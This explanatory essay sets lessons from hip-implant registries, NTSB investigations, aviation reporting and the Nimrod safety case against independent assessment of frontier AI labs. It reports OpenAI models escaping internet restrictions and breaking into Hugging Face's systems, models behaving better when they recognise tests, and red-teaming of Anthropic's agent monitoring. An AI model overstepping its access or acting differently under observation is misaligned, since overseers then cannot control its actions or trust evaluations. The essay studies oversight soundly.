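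Joint registries measure how often implants fail in patients. Hospitals report each joint replacement and any later operation to replace the implant, and the registry compares failure rates between models. In 2007 Australia's registry showed that surgeons were replacing DePuy's ASR hip implant unusually often. The FDA had cleared a version of it through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial and had not looked for this failure. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010, three years after the first warning, when data from England and Wales indicated that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons had put it into about 93,000 people.

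Monitoring works less well when it depends on the manufacturer. For about twenty years, until 2019, the FDA let some companies report device problems in summaries that the public could not see. These eventually covered about 5.7 million incidents.

Frontier AI gets much more testing before release than measurement afterwards, and most attention and money still go to the testing. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of deployed systems lacks validated methods and even a common vocabulary. The report proposes six categories of monitoring, including security, human factors and large-scale effects on society. The EU's AI Act already requires monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents for "high-risk" systems, a category separate from general-purpose models.

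Measuring AI models in use would be especially valuable because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. But a hip registry gets its data from hospitals, while the developer holds most of the records of what a model did for its users. Outsiders can't build an AI registry without the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

### Investigators and confidential reports

The NTSB has been independent of the US Department of Transportation since 1975. The department includes the FAA, so without that separation an investigator might have to criticise their own employer's certification decision. The board can investigate, publish and recommend, but it cannot ground an aircraft or change a rule.

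The Boeing 737's rudder is probably the best example of what this independence achieves. A 737 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, and the board could not at first determine why. Another crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. Investigators kept testing the rudder's control valve and made it malfunction by feeding hot hydraulic fluid into the valve when it was very cold. In 1999 they concluded that the valve had most likely jammed and driven the rudder in the opposite direction from the pilots' command. The FAA ordered a new rudder control system for the 737 in 2002. The board was under no pressure to defend the existing design and could return to the question its first investigation had left unanswered.

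Regulators can also take years to act on recommendations. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing 230 people, and that December the National Transportation Safety Board urged the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in tanks. The FAA issued its final rule in 2008.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes that did not end in a crash. In 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a hill, killing 92 people. A United crew had nearly hit the same hill a few weeks before and told their company, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in 1976. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

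Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in well over a million reports, so the promise of confidentiality evidently works. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to send. Somebody also still has to act on them. In late 2018 American pilots used the system to complain about the 737 MAX, including one captain who thought its flight manual was badly inadequate, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

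AI has had one investigation that resembles the NTSB's work. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

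The NTSB usually takes a year or more to investigate a major crash and has a legal right to the evidence, whereas METR and Redwood had only the access that OpenAI agreed to give them. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should answer and the access it might need, but no standing body is responsible for conducting such investigations.

Confidential reporting has made less progress. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how OpenAI let outside assessors into the company in November 2026. The assessors, from Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That may be enough for a technical question,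 but an employee with something awkward to reveal is in much the same position as a pilot in 1975, who had to report to the FAA.

### Safety cases and what would defeat them

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, calls for a safety case but sets no crash test or pass mark. The developer should search seriously for reasons why the argument in the safety case might be wrong, and tie its claims to indicators that would show, once the vehicles are on the road, that a claim is false.

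A company might claim, for example, that its cars fail to detect a road worker at night less than once in 10,000 encounters. After 50,000 encounters, it should expect fewer than five failures. If it counts 40, the claim is wrong and the safety case needs revision, even if every worker got out of the way. California's routine reports could omit all 40 because nothing malfunctioned and nobody was hit.

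UL 4600 offers a sensible way to look for misjudgements as well as malfunctions, but there is little evidence that it works. Nobody seems to have compared the crash records of companies that follow it with those of companies that don't. The developer also chooses the claims and indicators, so a careless company can write a weak safety case.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had recently helped the Ministry of Defence produce a safety case that was supposed to find this kind of hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that BAE had presented the work as finished although it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified".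 QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork to complete. Engineers could have found the hazard without a new test, by inspecting the compartment and reading old incident reports. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who operate the aircraft write them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

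The idea reached AI a few years ago. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI still called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Within two months, the company had introduced them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It is too early to know whether a safety case has changed a decision at OpenAI.

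Engineers can't state what would defeat a safety case unless someone has listed the ways the system could go wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Such a list is harder to make for a frontier model than it was for the Nimrod, because what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the other software around it.

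Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests having outsiders search for failures. The developer would state its safety claims, and evaluators working inside the company would try to verify or falsify them and publish the result. QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod shows that hiring an outsider isn't enough. Apollo Research would also benefit from the work it recommends, but an evaluator with a specific claim to disprove should find it harder to approve a document without reading it.

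### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside testers access a model remotely, as customers do, so they can see how it answers but not how the company supervises it. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Nuclear regulators, bank examiners and meat inspectors have long worked on site.

METR ran the first such exercise at a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. This shows that a short visit can find problems that a company's own staff have missed. But because one person tested only part of one company's monitoring, the result is weak evidence about the rest of Anthropic and no evidence about its competitors.

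A longer assessment followed from August to October, in which a small METR team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, computing records and internal test results. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

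According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check much of the assessment. The reason is legitimate, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

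The same access let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's framework includes an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An Illinois auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own procedure might not have raised that possibility.

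OpenAI's programme is newer, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. The staff will examine training and internal use as well as formal tests, which should help them detect models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

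*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, 2026) describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will have six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is validation because it assesses the quality of the tests, not the model's score. The staff can read the models' raw reasoning and OpenAI's safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

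The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be its most capable. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, so the findings should reach somebody with authority over the company, but outsiders will have to trust that committee to act.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has a point about standards, but its promise of employee-like access was a standard it set for itself.

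*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that embedded assessment takes up evaluators' and company staff's time and may crowd out other work. The paper recommends starting with three subjects: monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents may do, and model alignment. If the few qualified evaluators all spend the next year on these, they will have less time to assess manipulation or bias. The paper presents the three as a minimum and says evaluators should be free to follow unexpected findings.

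### How much an assessment can assure

"Independently assessed" could describe a week of remote tests or a year with full access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such assessments. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at the organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important.

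When the paper appeared in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Embedded assessments since then have provided AAL-2's deeper access in a few parts of two companies, but not its breadth.

The proposal borrows from several older remedies. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, since a model or its software can change within days. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of just confirming the company's, and a public-interest body would audit the auditors. The proposal covers more than the new American laws do, including harms that build up one person at a time, such as addiction to AI and encouragement of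 self-harm. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI and would gain from more demand for assessments. They also warn that auditing could decline into a checkbox exercise.

A company can earn credit for announcing any of these reforms, so the table separates finished work from plans as of early December 2026.

| Practice or proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | Finished; found unknown vulnerabilities |
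| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Finished, with little time and limited access |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | Finished; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Announced; no results |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Due to start this month; no results |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Introduced; effect unknown |
| AAL-2 audits of leading companies | Recommended as a near-term goal |
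| AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits | Not yet feasible |
| Sunset clauses for AI evaluations | Proposed |

### Access without evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection to embedded assessment. An evaluator can work in a developer's office for months and still learn little if the company chooses the documents or nobody has a good test for the risk. METR's work at Anthropic partly answers the objection, because access led to the discovery of new vulnerabilities and to a public disagreement. But METR's study of research speed gave the public a conclusion without its evidence, so readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement if METR has less reason to be lenient.

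In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk and "do more to protect AI companies than people". One of their examples is New York's hiring law, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. A favourable assessment can also reassure customers and regulators about far more than the assessor examined. This happened inside the Ministry of Defence with the Nimrod's safety case, when an independent adviser's approval made unfinished work look complete.

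Evaluators share some of these doubts. Apollo Research wrote that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to host several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. This would make it harder for one friendly assessor to represent the whole field, but it would also require more experts, who are in short supply.

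Disclosing the limits on an evaluation may be the easiest protection. Apollo Research has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions it worked under. Transluce plans to report which access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If a report lists no problems, readers could then tell whether Transluce looked and found none or was refused the access it needed to look.
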